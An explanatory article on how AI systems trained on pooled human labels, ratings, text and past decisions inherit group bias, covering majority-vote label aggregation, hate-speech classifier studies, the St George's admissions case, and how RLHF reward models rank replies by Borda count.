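# Bias in AI systems that reproduce aggregated human judgements

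## What are aggregated human judgements, and when is reproducing them a bias?

An aggregated human judgement is a single answer, score or pattern that combines the judgements of many people, such as a film's average star rating. Many AI systems learn from such judgements, often because nothing better exists. No instrument measures whether a comment is insulting or which of two summaries is clearer, so developers ask people or collect what people have already written and decided. A model trained this way learns much of what those people know. It can also learn group bias, a systematic difference in how a system treats or describes people by group (race, sex or dialect, for example) that the task does not justify.

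The material comes in four kinds:

- Labels. A developer pays people to sort examples: does this photo show a cat, is this comment abusive? Several raters (people who label data or score a model's outputs) usually see each item, and the developer often keeps only the majority label, the answer that most of them chose.
- Preference ratings. A chatbot user sees two replies to the same question and clicks on the better one. Choices like these feed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that raters prefer.
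- Written text. Nobody who posts a restaurant review thinks of it as labelling data, but the review records what its writer found good, normal or worth mentioning. Language models learn from enormous quantities of such writing.
- Records of past decisions. A bank's files on who got a loan and who did not are the pooled judgement of its loan officers over many years.

Training uses all these judgements in roughly the same way. The model produces an output for an example, and a program compares it with the label, choice, next word or decision that people gave. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this a very large number of times without ever checking whether the people were right. Where people disagreed about the same input, no single output can match all their answers, so training moves the model towards a compromise. If the penalty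 is the squared distance from each answer, the compromise is the average. If the model outputs probabilities, the compromise is usually the proportions in which people gave each answer.

### Why pooling works and where it stops

The case for pooling is old, and it is a good one. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, trace it to conditions that Francis Galton described in 1907: if people judge independently and without much bias, their combined judgement is on average better than their individual ones. Some simple algebra shows why, and also shows what happens when the second condition fails. Write each person's judgement as

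judgement = truth + shared lean + individual error

The shared lean is an error that most of the people make in the same direction. The individual error is the rest of each person's error, which makes some people's judgements too high and others' too low. The truth is part of every judgement, so it remains in the average of *n* people's judgements, as does the shared lean. The individual errors partly cancel. If they are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n.

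Suppose 1,000 raters estimate a quantity whose true value is 50. Their estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points and a shared lean of 3 points upwards. The standard deviation of their average is 20/√1000, or about 0.6, so the average will nearly always land between 51.8 and 54.2, a range that excludes the true value. Adding another 9,000 raters would cut this standard deviation to 0.2 without reducing the lean, which makes the lean easier to mistake for a finding. With only nine raters, the standard deviation of the average would be almost 7 points and nobody would notice the lean. The lean becomes the larger of the two errors at about 45 raters.

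Bias does not make the crowd less accurate than its members. In the example, the expected squared error is 409 for one rater (400 from the individual spread and 9 from the lean) and 9.4 for the average. Davis-Stober and colleagues found the same pattern when they re-analysed data from a sports-betting experiment. The bettors were biased and the crowd was not particularly accurate, but it still beat a bettor picked at random. A crowd can therefore be biased and still do better than one person, so the fact that it does better is little evidence about whether it is biased.

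Judges can also share a bias to varying degrees. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates the part of a bias that every judge has from the part that only the judges on one panel share, perhaps because they had the same training. If the biases that vary from judge to judge have a correlation of ρ within the panel, the variance of their average over *k* judges is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k], where σ is here the standard deviation of those biases. This variance never falls below ρσ², however large *k* is. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging twelve judges reduces these biases only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, although it shrinks chance errors to 0.29 of one judge's. Choosing a different panel might help with a bias that only the panel shares, but not with one that every judge has.

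Votes behave a little differently from averages. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that when voters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the vote share in a committee of a thousand varies about as much as it would among ten independent voters. The majority still converges on the truth as the committee grows, provided that the shared influences never push voters below an even chance of being right. But extra votes can't correct the cases where most voters are wrong together. A mild lean in yes-or-no labels may therefore do harm on only a few items. If those items mostly concern one group of people, the result is group bias.

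A real shared lean can be far bigger than 3 points. In January 2022 the polling company YouGov asked Americans, in two samples of 1,000, to guess what percentage of US adults belong to each of 43 groups. The average guess for Black Americans was 41%, while the true figure was 12%. With samples of that size, chance explains at most a point or two of the gap. Median guesses were somewhat more accurate than means, but still erred in the same direction. When YouGov repeated the exercise in 2025 with 3,906 people and five groups, respondents again greatly overestimated small groups and underestimated most large ones.

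Researchers disagree about why people overestimate the size of small groups. YouGov favours the explanation that people who are unsure of a figure shade their guess towards 50%, which would also explain why they estimate that 34% of adults are left-handed, when the true figure is 10–12%. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that the error begins earlier, because rare groups stand out in perception and memory. Neither explanation depends on hostility towards those groups. A more mixed panel would not obviously fix the problem either. Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interplay between social contact and media exposure*, surveyed 866 people and found that more than half of the white respondents, and more than half of the respondents of colour, overestimated the share of people of colour in the country.

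### Biased by which standard?

A model that copied the YouGov crowd exactly would answer 41% when asked what share of US adults are Black. Whether that answer is biased depends on what it is compared with. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard and point out that the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. Four standards matter most for models that learn from pooled judgements.

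One is a checkable fact. By that standard the model is wrong by 29 points.

Another standard is what the population thinks, and by that standard the model has no error. A pollster who wants to know what Americans believe would want the answer 41%, and would have to call a model biased if it gave the correct figure of 12%.

The views of the people affected are a third standard, and they need not match the population's. Black respondents put the figure at 52% on average and everyone else at about 39%, so the pooled answer sits close to the larger group's view and 11 points away from the smaller one's. (In this case the smaller group was further from the truth. Asking the people affected is no shortcut to the facts; it matters more for questions such as whether a joke demeans them, where no census can settle the answer.)

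The last is a norm of equal treatment, under which people should not fare worse because of their group. Equal treatment does not always mean identical treatment. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the US military draft, which applies to men and not to women, so a model that treated the sexes alike on this point would get the law wrong. They therefore separate tests of fact from tests of values.

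People often switch between standards without saying so. The entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science covers "inaccurate" and "discriminatory" results in a single definition, although a system can easily produce one without the other. The standards can also conflict. Danks and London describe a model that helps to allocate healthcare and so shapes the future population. Its developers might deliberately train it on data that depart from today's statistics, introducing a statistical bias to avoid a moral one.

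The 41% guess affects nobody until someone acts on it, so a better example for the equal-treatment standard is a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes the case. A member of staff wrote the program to take over the first screening. He studied how the admissions staff made their choices and modified the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all of the initial selection. The application form did not mention race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record, and as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed one purely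 because of sex or racial origin.

The programmer did by hand what machine learning does automatically through training. The school had also hoped that the program would remove inconsistencies in how its staff chose applicants, which correspond to individual error in the formula above. The program retained what the selectors had in common and copied the panel's decisions very well. The Commission for Racial Equality nevertheless found that the school had discriminated. According to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), the school accepted the finding and changed its admissions procedures.

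### The mirror argument

Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias already in the system. People usually defend models like this one on the same grounds. They argue that a model that accurately reflects society is not biased, that society is at fault if the results are ugly, and that changing the model would only make it less accurate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a philosophical version of this argument by Benjamin Eva, who holds that a group's average risk score should match the rate at which the predicted outcome occurs in that group. On his view, if one group defaults on loans more often than another, giving both the same average score would be unfair to everyone else.

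The question is also political. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order objecting to a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" on the ground that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" (Colorado Politics, 2025). Critics disputed that the order was about truth. Tech Policy Press' *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights* called the reasoning forced and described it as part of a wider attack on disparate-impact liability, the legal rule that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law, and the new version is due to apply from January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). A federal proposal still singled out the old law in July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*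 (2026).

The defence tends to confuse reproducing facts about people with reproducing judgements of them. The St George's program reflected how selectors graded applicants, which is not the same as which applicants would make good doctors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which an employer wants reliable staff and relies on references, but previous bosses were quicker to call a woman unreliable than a man who missed just as many days. A model that reproduced those references perfectly would misdescribe the women. Eva's principle does not justify such a model, because it requires scores to match what people really do, and the references do not. Much of the material that models learn from is also opinion about people, with no record of outcomes.

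Accurate data are a harder case. The average Black American has less wealth and a lower income than the average white American, so a bank's model may score Black applicants lower even without data on race. If the scores predict repayment correctly, the reply to the mirror argument is that the bank doesn't only describe applicants but also turns some of them down. If past discrimination explains why they have less money, the refusal carries that injustice forward. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls this compounding injustice. She treats it as a reason that other reasons can outweigh, which seems right, because a bank that ignored repayment altogether would also lend to people who would be worse off for borrowing. Still, accurate predictions do not settle whether it is fair to treat people differently. Airports screen every passenger's bags although passengers do not all pose the same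 risk, and most people regard that as fair.

The two sides disagree here about whether someone who acts on a true prediction is accountable for the history that made it true. Someone who says no can still apply the mirror argument to accurate records of outcomes, but it would not excuse St George's.

### Harm through decisions and harm through portrayal

A decision harmed the applicants who did not get an interview at St George's. In this kind of harm, a system, or a person relying on one, allocates something valuable, such as a place, a job or a loan, and some people get less of it because of their group. Philosophers and computer scientists have written most about this kind of harm, and it is the easier kind to count.

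A system can harm people by how it portrays them, even when it makes no decision about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Safiya Noble's finding that searches for "Black girls" returned largely pornography, and Latanya Sweeney's that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25% more likely than searches for white-sounding ones to bring up a result related to an arrest record. Scholars who object to these results regard them as unfair even if a statistical difference between the groups lies behind them, because a stereotype can still do damage or be demeaning in itself. Their reasoning also answers the mirror argument, which here would be that the results only follow what people publish and click on.

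One person can suffer both kinds of harm. An employer who looks up an applicant's name and sees a result about arrest records may never mention it, and the applicant will not know why the employer didn't call.

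## How does combining many judgements into one answer lose a group's view?

A classifier usually learns from one label per example, but raters often disagree, so someone has to choose a rule for combining their answers. When a question has a checkable answer, the choice of rule mostly affects accuracy. If four people label a photo "cat" and a fifth labels it "dog", a majority vote can discard the fifth answer without losing anything useful. But if five people judge whether a phrase is insulting, the one who disagrees may be the only one it insults, and a majority vote discards that person's view.

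### Four ways to reach one label

The most common rule for combining judgements is majority vote, which keeps only the majority label. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and described majority vote as standard practice.

Averaging keeps a little more information than a majority vote. If two of five raters call a comment abusive, the label becomes 0.4 instead of "not abusive". The 0.4 shows how much the raters disagreed, but not which raters called the comment abusive.

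Some developers send disputed items to an expert instead. In smaller datasets, the expert is often one of the study's authors, as Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) point out in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*.

There are also statistical methods, which weight raters by how reliable they seem. The classic one dates from 1979 and takes its name from its inventors, Dawid and Skene. The procedure, as *DAiSEE* (2016) gives it, has four steps:

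1. Use everyone's labels to guess the right answer for each item.
2. Compare each rater with those guesses and work out the rater's error rate.
3. Guess the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Dawid–Skene has no correct answers to check raters against, so it treats a rater as reliable if they tend to agree with the others. This works well when each item has a right answer and raters make their errors independently. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which two of the twelve raters were wrong more often than right. With five labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered the correct answer for 94% of items and majority vote for 87%.

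### Five raters and one phrase

Take a phrase aimed at a group that makes up 20% of the rater pool. Suppose that 90% of that group's members find it offensive, and 20% of everyone else. The chance that a randomly chosen rater calls it offensive is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

With five raters, at least three have to say "offensive" for that to become the majority label. The probability is

10(0.34)³(0.66)² + 5(0.34)⁴(0.66) + (0.34)⁵ ≈ 0.22

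So the phrase is labelled "not offensive" about 78% of the time, although nine in ten of the people it targets would disagree. This can happen even if no rater is careless or hostile, because the label depends on who is on the panel. Five raters from the targeted group would label the phrase "offensive" 99% of the time, while five from outside it would do so 6% of the time.

About a third of random five-person panels would have nobody from the targeted group, and half of three-person panels would have nobody from it. Real panels often have fewer than five people. For example, *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) analysed a public collection of about 136,000 hate-speech labels, which has roughly 3.5 raters per post.

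Adding raters, the usual way to reduce individual error, makes the problem worse here. The chance of an "offensive" majority falls to about 5% with 25 raters and to less than one in a thousand with 101, because two thirds of the pool do not find the phrase offensive and a larger panel is more likely to reflect that. Averaging also hides the group's view, because the average settles at 0.34, the same as if 34% of every group objected. A moderation tool that removes posts scoring above 0.5 would leave the phrase up in both cases.

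The label "not offensive" accurately reflects what most raters think, but it is almost useless as a guide to what the phrase means to the people it targets. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) makes the general point that majority votes often obscure the opinion of the group a statement is about.

### Why weighting and experts may not help

Dawid–Skene can suppress a group's view more than a plain vote does. In its simplest version, with two possible answers, the vote of a rater with an estimated error rate of *e* is weighted by ln((1 − *e*)/*e*). Suppose the targeted group disagrees with everyone else on 30% of the items. The method's first guesses mostly match the larger group's answers, so it might estimate an error rate of 30% for the targeted group and 5% for everyone else. A vote from the targeted group then has a weight of 0.85, and a vote from outside it has a weight of 2.94.

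On an unusually favourable panel, three members of the targeted group might all say "offensive" while two outsiders say "not offensive". A majority vote would side with the three. Dawid–Skene would overrule them, because it gives their answers a total weight of 2.5 and the outsiders' answers a total weight of 5.9.

Those error rates are invented, but Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, found the same weakness in a larger simulation. They created 150 raters, split 80/20 into two groups, and 500 items with five labels each, then varied the share of items on which the groups held different opinions. As that share rose, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and three related methods stayed accurate about the larger group's opinion but became less accurate about the smaller group's. Ivey and colleagues warn that a developer using such methods could mistake good raters who disagree for poor raters.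 The simulation simplifies real disagreement by giving each group a single opinion on every item.

Expert adjudication swaps the majority's leanings for one person's, and the two may not differ much. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, studied a collection of online posts sorted into eleven kinds of sexism. The expert's label matched the majority label 84% of the time. Five kinds that raters easily overlook, including backhanded compliments and condescending advice, made up 11% of the labels under majority vote and 12% under the expert. When the researchers kept whichever label the fewest raters had chosen, the figure was 26%. (Choosing the least popular label is bound to favour rare categories, so 26% is not the right answer. It does show how much of this material at least one rater had noticed.)

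### What happened in real datasets

Much of the later work on this problem builds on Prabhakaran and colleagues' study. They used three datasets that kept each rater's individual answers. The datasets covered hate speech, sentiment and six emotions, which made eight yes-or-no tasks. They found the majority label for each item, then measured each rater's agreement with those labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

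On some tasks, such as spotting joy, the majority label matched most raters' judgements about equally well. On disgust, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) below 0.3 with the majority label. On sentiment, about a third of the 1,481 raters had similarly low agreement with it. If anything, these scores overstate agreement, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority.

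The researchers then used the sentiment dataset, which recorded who the raters were, to check whether the majority label fit some groups worse than others. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant (p = 0.03) but modest difference. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.26, five times the gap, so a rater's race is a weak guide to how well the majority label represents that rater. Differences by gender and by political affiliation were not significant. The researchers also had to leave out groups with fewer than 50 raters, among them two Middle Eastern raters and four Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders, so the analysis can't show how well the majority label represents the smallest groups.

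Some disagreement between raters surely comes from poor work, but much of it seems to reflect differences in point of view. Pandya and colleagues had an expert look at 100 disputed posts from a second sexism dataset. The expert judged that 69% of the disagreements came from a point of view that someone could explain and defend, and that the rest were noise. This is only one person's judgement, but other kinds of evidence support it. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as more ratings were collected, which would not happen if carelessness were the only cause.

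*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines disagreement in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three raters. The raters disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. They also highlighted the words behind their choices, which makes it possible to check whether they disagreed because one of them had misread the post. Among pairs who split between "hateful" and "offensive", 58% had highlighted sets of words that overlapped by at least half, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. These raters seem to have read the post the same way but disagreed about where offensive becomes hateful. HateXplain contains nothing about who its raters were, so it is impossible to tell whether these differences follow group membership.

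Majority labels discard real opinions along with mistakes. How often those opinions belong to a particular group is much less certain, partly because many datasets omit the information needed to tell.

### From the labels to the classifier

A majority vote gives a post the same label whether raters split 2–1 or agreed unanimously, so training on that label gives a model no information about whether they disagreed. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a standard language model on HateXplain's majority labels. It matched the label on 80% of the posts raters had agreed about and 58% of the disputed ones. When it misclassified posts on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 71%.

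Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) traced a shared bias from raters to labels to models in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*. First, 857 American adults rated a typical member of each of eight groups (Muslims, immigrants and liberals, for example) on traits such as friendliness and intelligence. They then labelled 56 contentious posts about those groups from the social network Gab. Participants used the label "hate speech" slightly more often for posts about groups they thought more competent, about 3% more for each extra point on an eight-point scale. They disagreed with one another more about posts that mentioned groups they thought less competent.

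The second study looked at the majority labels in a corpus of 27,665 Gab posts. This time the researchers measured stereotypes by how closely a group's name is associated with words for competence or warmth in Wikipedia articles. Disagreement was again higher for groups with a less competent image. However, posts about those groups were *more* likely to be labelled hate speech. The raters were trained research assistants, mostly young, educated and liberal, and may have been more alert to attacks on such groups. Or people on Gab may have attacked those groups more.

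In the third study the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on this corpus, 100 times each. All three were more likely to raise a false alarm, by flagging a harmless post as hate speech, when the post mentioned a group with a cold or incompetent image. For the classifier based on the language model BERT, each one-point rise in a group's competence score went with about 20% fewer false alarms. Its false-alarm rate was 3% for harmless posts mentioning "Buddhist" and 100% for those mentioning "bisexual". (Some terms were rare in the corpus, so individual figures like these are less solid than the trend.)

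BERT had already learned stereotypes from the text it was first trained on, which could explain the pattern even if the raters' labels had no effect. But a classifier based on word counts, with no such earlier training, showed the same association, though more weakly. Some of the bias therefore seems to come from the labels and the mix of posts, but the studies can't separate their effects. The studies also cover only one English-language corpus. They are good evidence that stereotypes and errors are correlated, but weaker evidence that raters' stereotypes cause the errors.

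### When the group disagrees with itself

An obvious response to the five-rater example is to let the targeted group label the phrases that target it. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tried this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. They recruited 21 raters from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities and gave them 100 posts for each of three slurs. For each post, the raters said whether they would want a moderation system to report it if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would want it reported if the author did not.

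They agreed very little. On Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement did not exceed 0.33 on any question for any slur. On the question about reporting a post by an author from the group, it was between 0.17 and 0.20. Interviews suggested that upbringing and personal history explained part of the disagreement. The 90% in the worked example may therefore be too high. Replacing the panel with members of the targeted group changes whose majority decides the answer, but the minority's judgements are still lost. This is one reason some researchers train models to predict each rater's judgements instead.

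Chance and colleagues also compared the raters' answers with scores from Perspective API, a widely used tool for detecting abusive comments. For posts containing the n-word, the average gap between the tool's score and the share of raters who would report the post was 0.14 when raters imagined an author from outside the group and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. The tool scores only the text, and its scores for these posts were much closer to how raters would judge an outsider. For the slur against women, the pattern was slightly reversed. Each slur had only six to nine raters, all recruited through AI research networks, so these figures are preliminary and don't represent the views of any community.

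### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Even the right panel members can give the wrong labels if they answer a different question from the one the model will face. Developers often ask raters about facts (does this comment contain obscene language?) and then apply a rule to the answers (obscene comments break the policy). Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed in *Judging facts, judging norms* that this is not equivalent to asking people whether the comment breaks the policy.

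The researchers invented four codes, covering dress, school meals, dogs in a block of flats and comments on a forum. Each code had 2,000 items to judge, and an item broke the code if it had any one of three listed features. For every item, 20 raters who did not know the code said which features were present, and the researchers worked out from this whether the item broke the code. Another 20 raters read the code and judged directly whether the item broke it.

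Answers to the factual questions produced more violations every time. The difference averaged less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Telling the factual raters the setting, such as an office or a school, did not remove the difference. The researchers did not test why people are more lenient when they apply a rule. They suggest that raters give borderline cases the benefit of the doubt because wrongly finding a violation may harm a dog's owner, whereas wrongly calling the dog large only misdescribes it.

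Models trained on the factual labels raised more false alarms under all four codes because the factual raters had attached the label "violation" to more borderline items. A model learns which sorts of item carry that label, but not why raters chose it. If 60% of people would call a certain dog large but only 45% would say that it breaks the rule, a majority vote on the factual question bans a dog that a majority vote on the rule would permit. Any one of the three features is enough for a violation, so small excesses on each of them also add up. Training on the factual labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20–40% random noise to the training labels.

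Using twenty raters per item did not help, because the wording of the question pushed them in the same direction. This shared lean is not necessarily a bias against a particular group. In a preliminary check on the forum comments, the factual labels raised the predicted rate of violations only slightly more for comments mentioning women (14.6 points) than for those mentioning men (13.5 points). The wider worry is that developers use factual labels this way in real systems, and Balagopalan and colleagues name Perspective API as an example.

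### Summaries instead of votes

A language model that summarises responses to a public consultation has to turn many texts into one without a vote. Pooling ratings of chatbot replies poses a similar problem. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarised written opinions from the US public. For two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, 1,000 people each gave an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from what most Americans believe. A separate model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored how well each summary captured each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

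All 18 models captured the self-described minority opinions less well than the other opinions. The gap was as much as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers instead defined a minority opinion as one with statistically unusual content, whatever its author believed, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. When they split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap fell to 0.001 or 0.002, so the relative size of the groups does not explain the result.

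Even with that control, the scoring model may itself give lower marks to odd or hesitant opinions. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48, and a gap of 0.02 is small enough for such a bias to matter.

The two definitions picked out almost entirely different people. Those who thought they were in a minority often held fairly common views but expressed them with a lot of uncertainty. Most of the statistically unusual people didn't know they were unusual, like the person who supported tariffs because they might restart conversations about race. The researchers think a model identifying the main themes leaves out the first kind of opinion because it is hesitant and the second because hardly anyone else makes the same argument.

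## Whose preferences count when chatbots are trained on ratings?

People can rate only a tiny fraction of the replies a chatbot could write, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies raters would prefer. All the leading labs use RLHF, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). The reward model gives each reply to a prompt a single score, even when people disagree about how good the reply is.

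### From a click to a chatbot

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure:

1. The developer gives a prompt to a language model and collects two replies.
2. A rater picks the better one. Many raters do this for many prompts.
3. The developer trains the reward model on these choices, so that it gives higher scores to the replies that raters preferred.
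4. The developer tunes the chatbot towards replies with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

To turn choices into scores, the developer needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, the predicted split is even. If A leads by 1, A is predicted to win 73% of the time, and if A leads by 3, 95%. Conversely, if A wins a share *p* of the comparisons, the gap that fits is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Training adjusts all the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

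The formula suits one person whose choices are slightly inconsistent, but RLHF applies it to many people at once. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the preferences of a "mythical user", an imaginary person whose tastes would best explain all the raters' choices. If 60% of raters firmly prefer one reply and 40% firmly prefer the other, the mythical user only slightly prefers the first.

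### What the reward model never sees

The reward model receives the prompt and the replies but no information about the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model. It includes who the rater is, lapses of attention, and how the rater interprets the instructions, since one person may reward helpfulness where another rewards caution.

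A reward model combines people's choices into a single score for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these scores rank replies by their Borda count, a measure used in voting. A reply's Borda count is how often, on average, people prefer it to the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

Once training has found the best fit, each reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. If the prediction were too low, raising the reply's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the reply that wins more often must have the higher score.

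### A mild preference against a strong need

Suppose 80% of users slightly prefer reply A, which gives them a benefit of 1, and the other 20% badly need reply B, which gives them a benefit of 10. Neither group benefits from the other reply. If everyone picks the reply that is better for them, A wins 80% of the comparisons and its score is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher than B's. But the average benefit across all users is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for B. The comparisons record which reply each person preferred but not by how much, so the scores would be the same if B gave the 20% a benefit of 10,000.

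Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention it less. The chatbot becomes slightly better for most users, but some low-income students never find out how they could afford college.

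A more representative sample of students would not necessarily help, because the rule would still depend on how many students prefer one answer to another. It would help if students mentioned money in their prompts, because the reward model could then learn a different score for conversations that reveal family income. The students most at risk are those who don't think to mention it.

Tuning can then make a chatbot give the majority's preferred reply almost every time. In the ideal case, the tuned chatbot gives a reply with a probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(*k* × score), where *k* is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. Suppose a chatbot used to give A and B equally often, and A scores 1.39 higher than B. With *k* = 1, the tuned chatbot gives A 80% of the time, matching the share of users who prefer it. With *k* = 3, it gives A more than 98%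 of the time.

### A compromise can beat the majority's favourite

RLHF gives the same result as majority rule when there are only two replies, but it may not when there are three. Suppose that 60% of raters rank the replies A, B, C from best to worst, while 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
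| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters rank A first, so A would beat either rival in a head-to-head vote. But B has the highest Borda count, so the reward model ranks B first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these numbers gives B a score about 0.3 higher than A's, which predicts that raters will prefer B to A 58% of the time, when only 40% of them do.

Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some people love and others hate. Critics object that this rewards blandness. The rule can help or hurt a minority. The 40% get their favourite here, but the students who needed the Pell Grant did not get theirs.

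B also wins only if C is included. Without C, A wins 60 to 40. C could easily be a slightly clumsier version of B, since every rater ranks it just below B. Language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the scores can therefore depend on which replies the model generated for comparison, as well as on what people want.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of replies before they train the reward model, a step that looks like routine data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head votes they win. A wins two such votes and B wins one, so the same ratings now produce a chatbot that prefers A instead of B.

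Raters could also change the outcome by lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider this incentive to misreport a weakness of RLHF, though a rater would need a fair idea of how everyone else was voting to exploit it.

Real reward models only approximate the Borda count, because they must score replies that nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that a simple reward model, which adds up weighted features of a reply, can give the lower of two scores to the reply that every rater prefers. Sometimes no set of scores fits the pooled choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three replies: two thirds of raters prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third,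 and two thirds prefer the third to the first. To fit these choices, the first reply would have to score log 2 higher than the second, the second log 2 higher than the third, and the third log 2 higher than the first, which is impossible. The reward model fits best when it scores all three the same, as if nobody had a preference.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a spread of scores for each reply. One version gives every reply a bell curve with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, and calculates the chance that A beats B as

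Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people's choices about a reply vary in a way that its text doesn't explain, a wider curve fits them better. A wide curve therefore warns the developer that something hidden is affecting the ratings.

The researchers tested this on a public set of ratings from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful reply, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers mixed the two halves without labelling them for the reward model. When they trained the bell-curve version on either half alone, the text of the replies explained 77–89% of the variation in scores. On the mixture it explained only 53%, so the method did detect that information was missing.

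The researchers then tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of these prompts. A second version of the new method, which spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, did so for 32% when the researchers ranked replies by average score, and for 13% when they used the bottom 1% of the spread. It identified the more helpful reply to harmless prompts 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model.

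The hidden context in this test was the question that raters were answering, so the result is only indirect evidence about disagreements between groups of people. A developer also can't tell from a wide spread who disagrees or who has more at stake. The cautious rule of penalising wide spreads worked against harmful replies, but it could make the chatbot mention the Pell Grant even less, because information that is useless to most students and vital to a few also has a wide spread.

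### How far does RLHF fall short of the average benefit?

Much of this criticism uses the average benefit to users as the standard. The usual justification is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises. Society must rank options by the sum of individual benefits if society and individuals both choose consistently under uncertainty, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between options whenever all individuals are. People can still reject the standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

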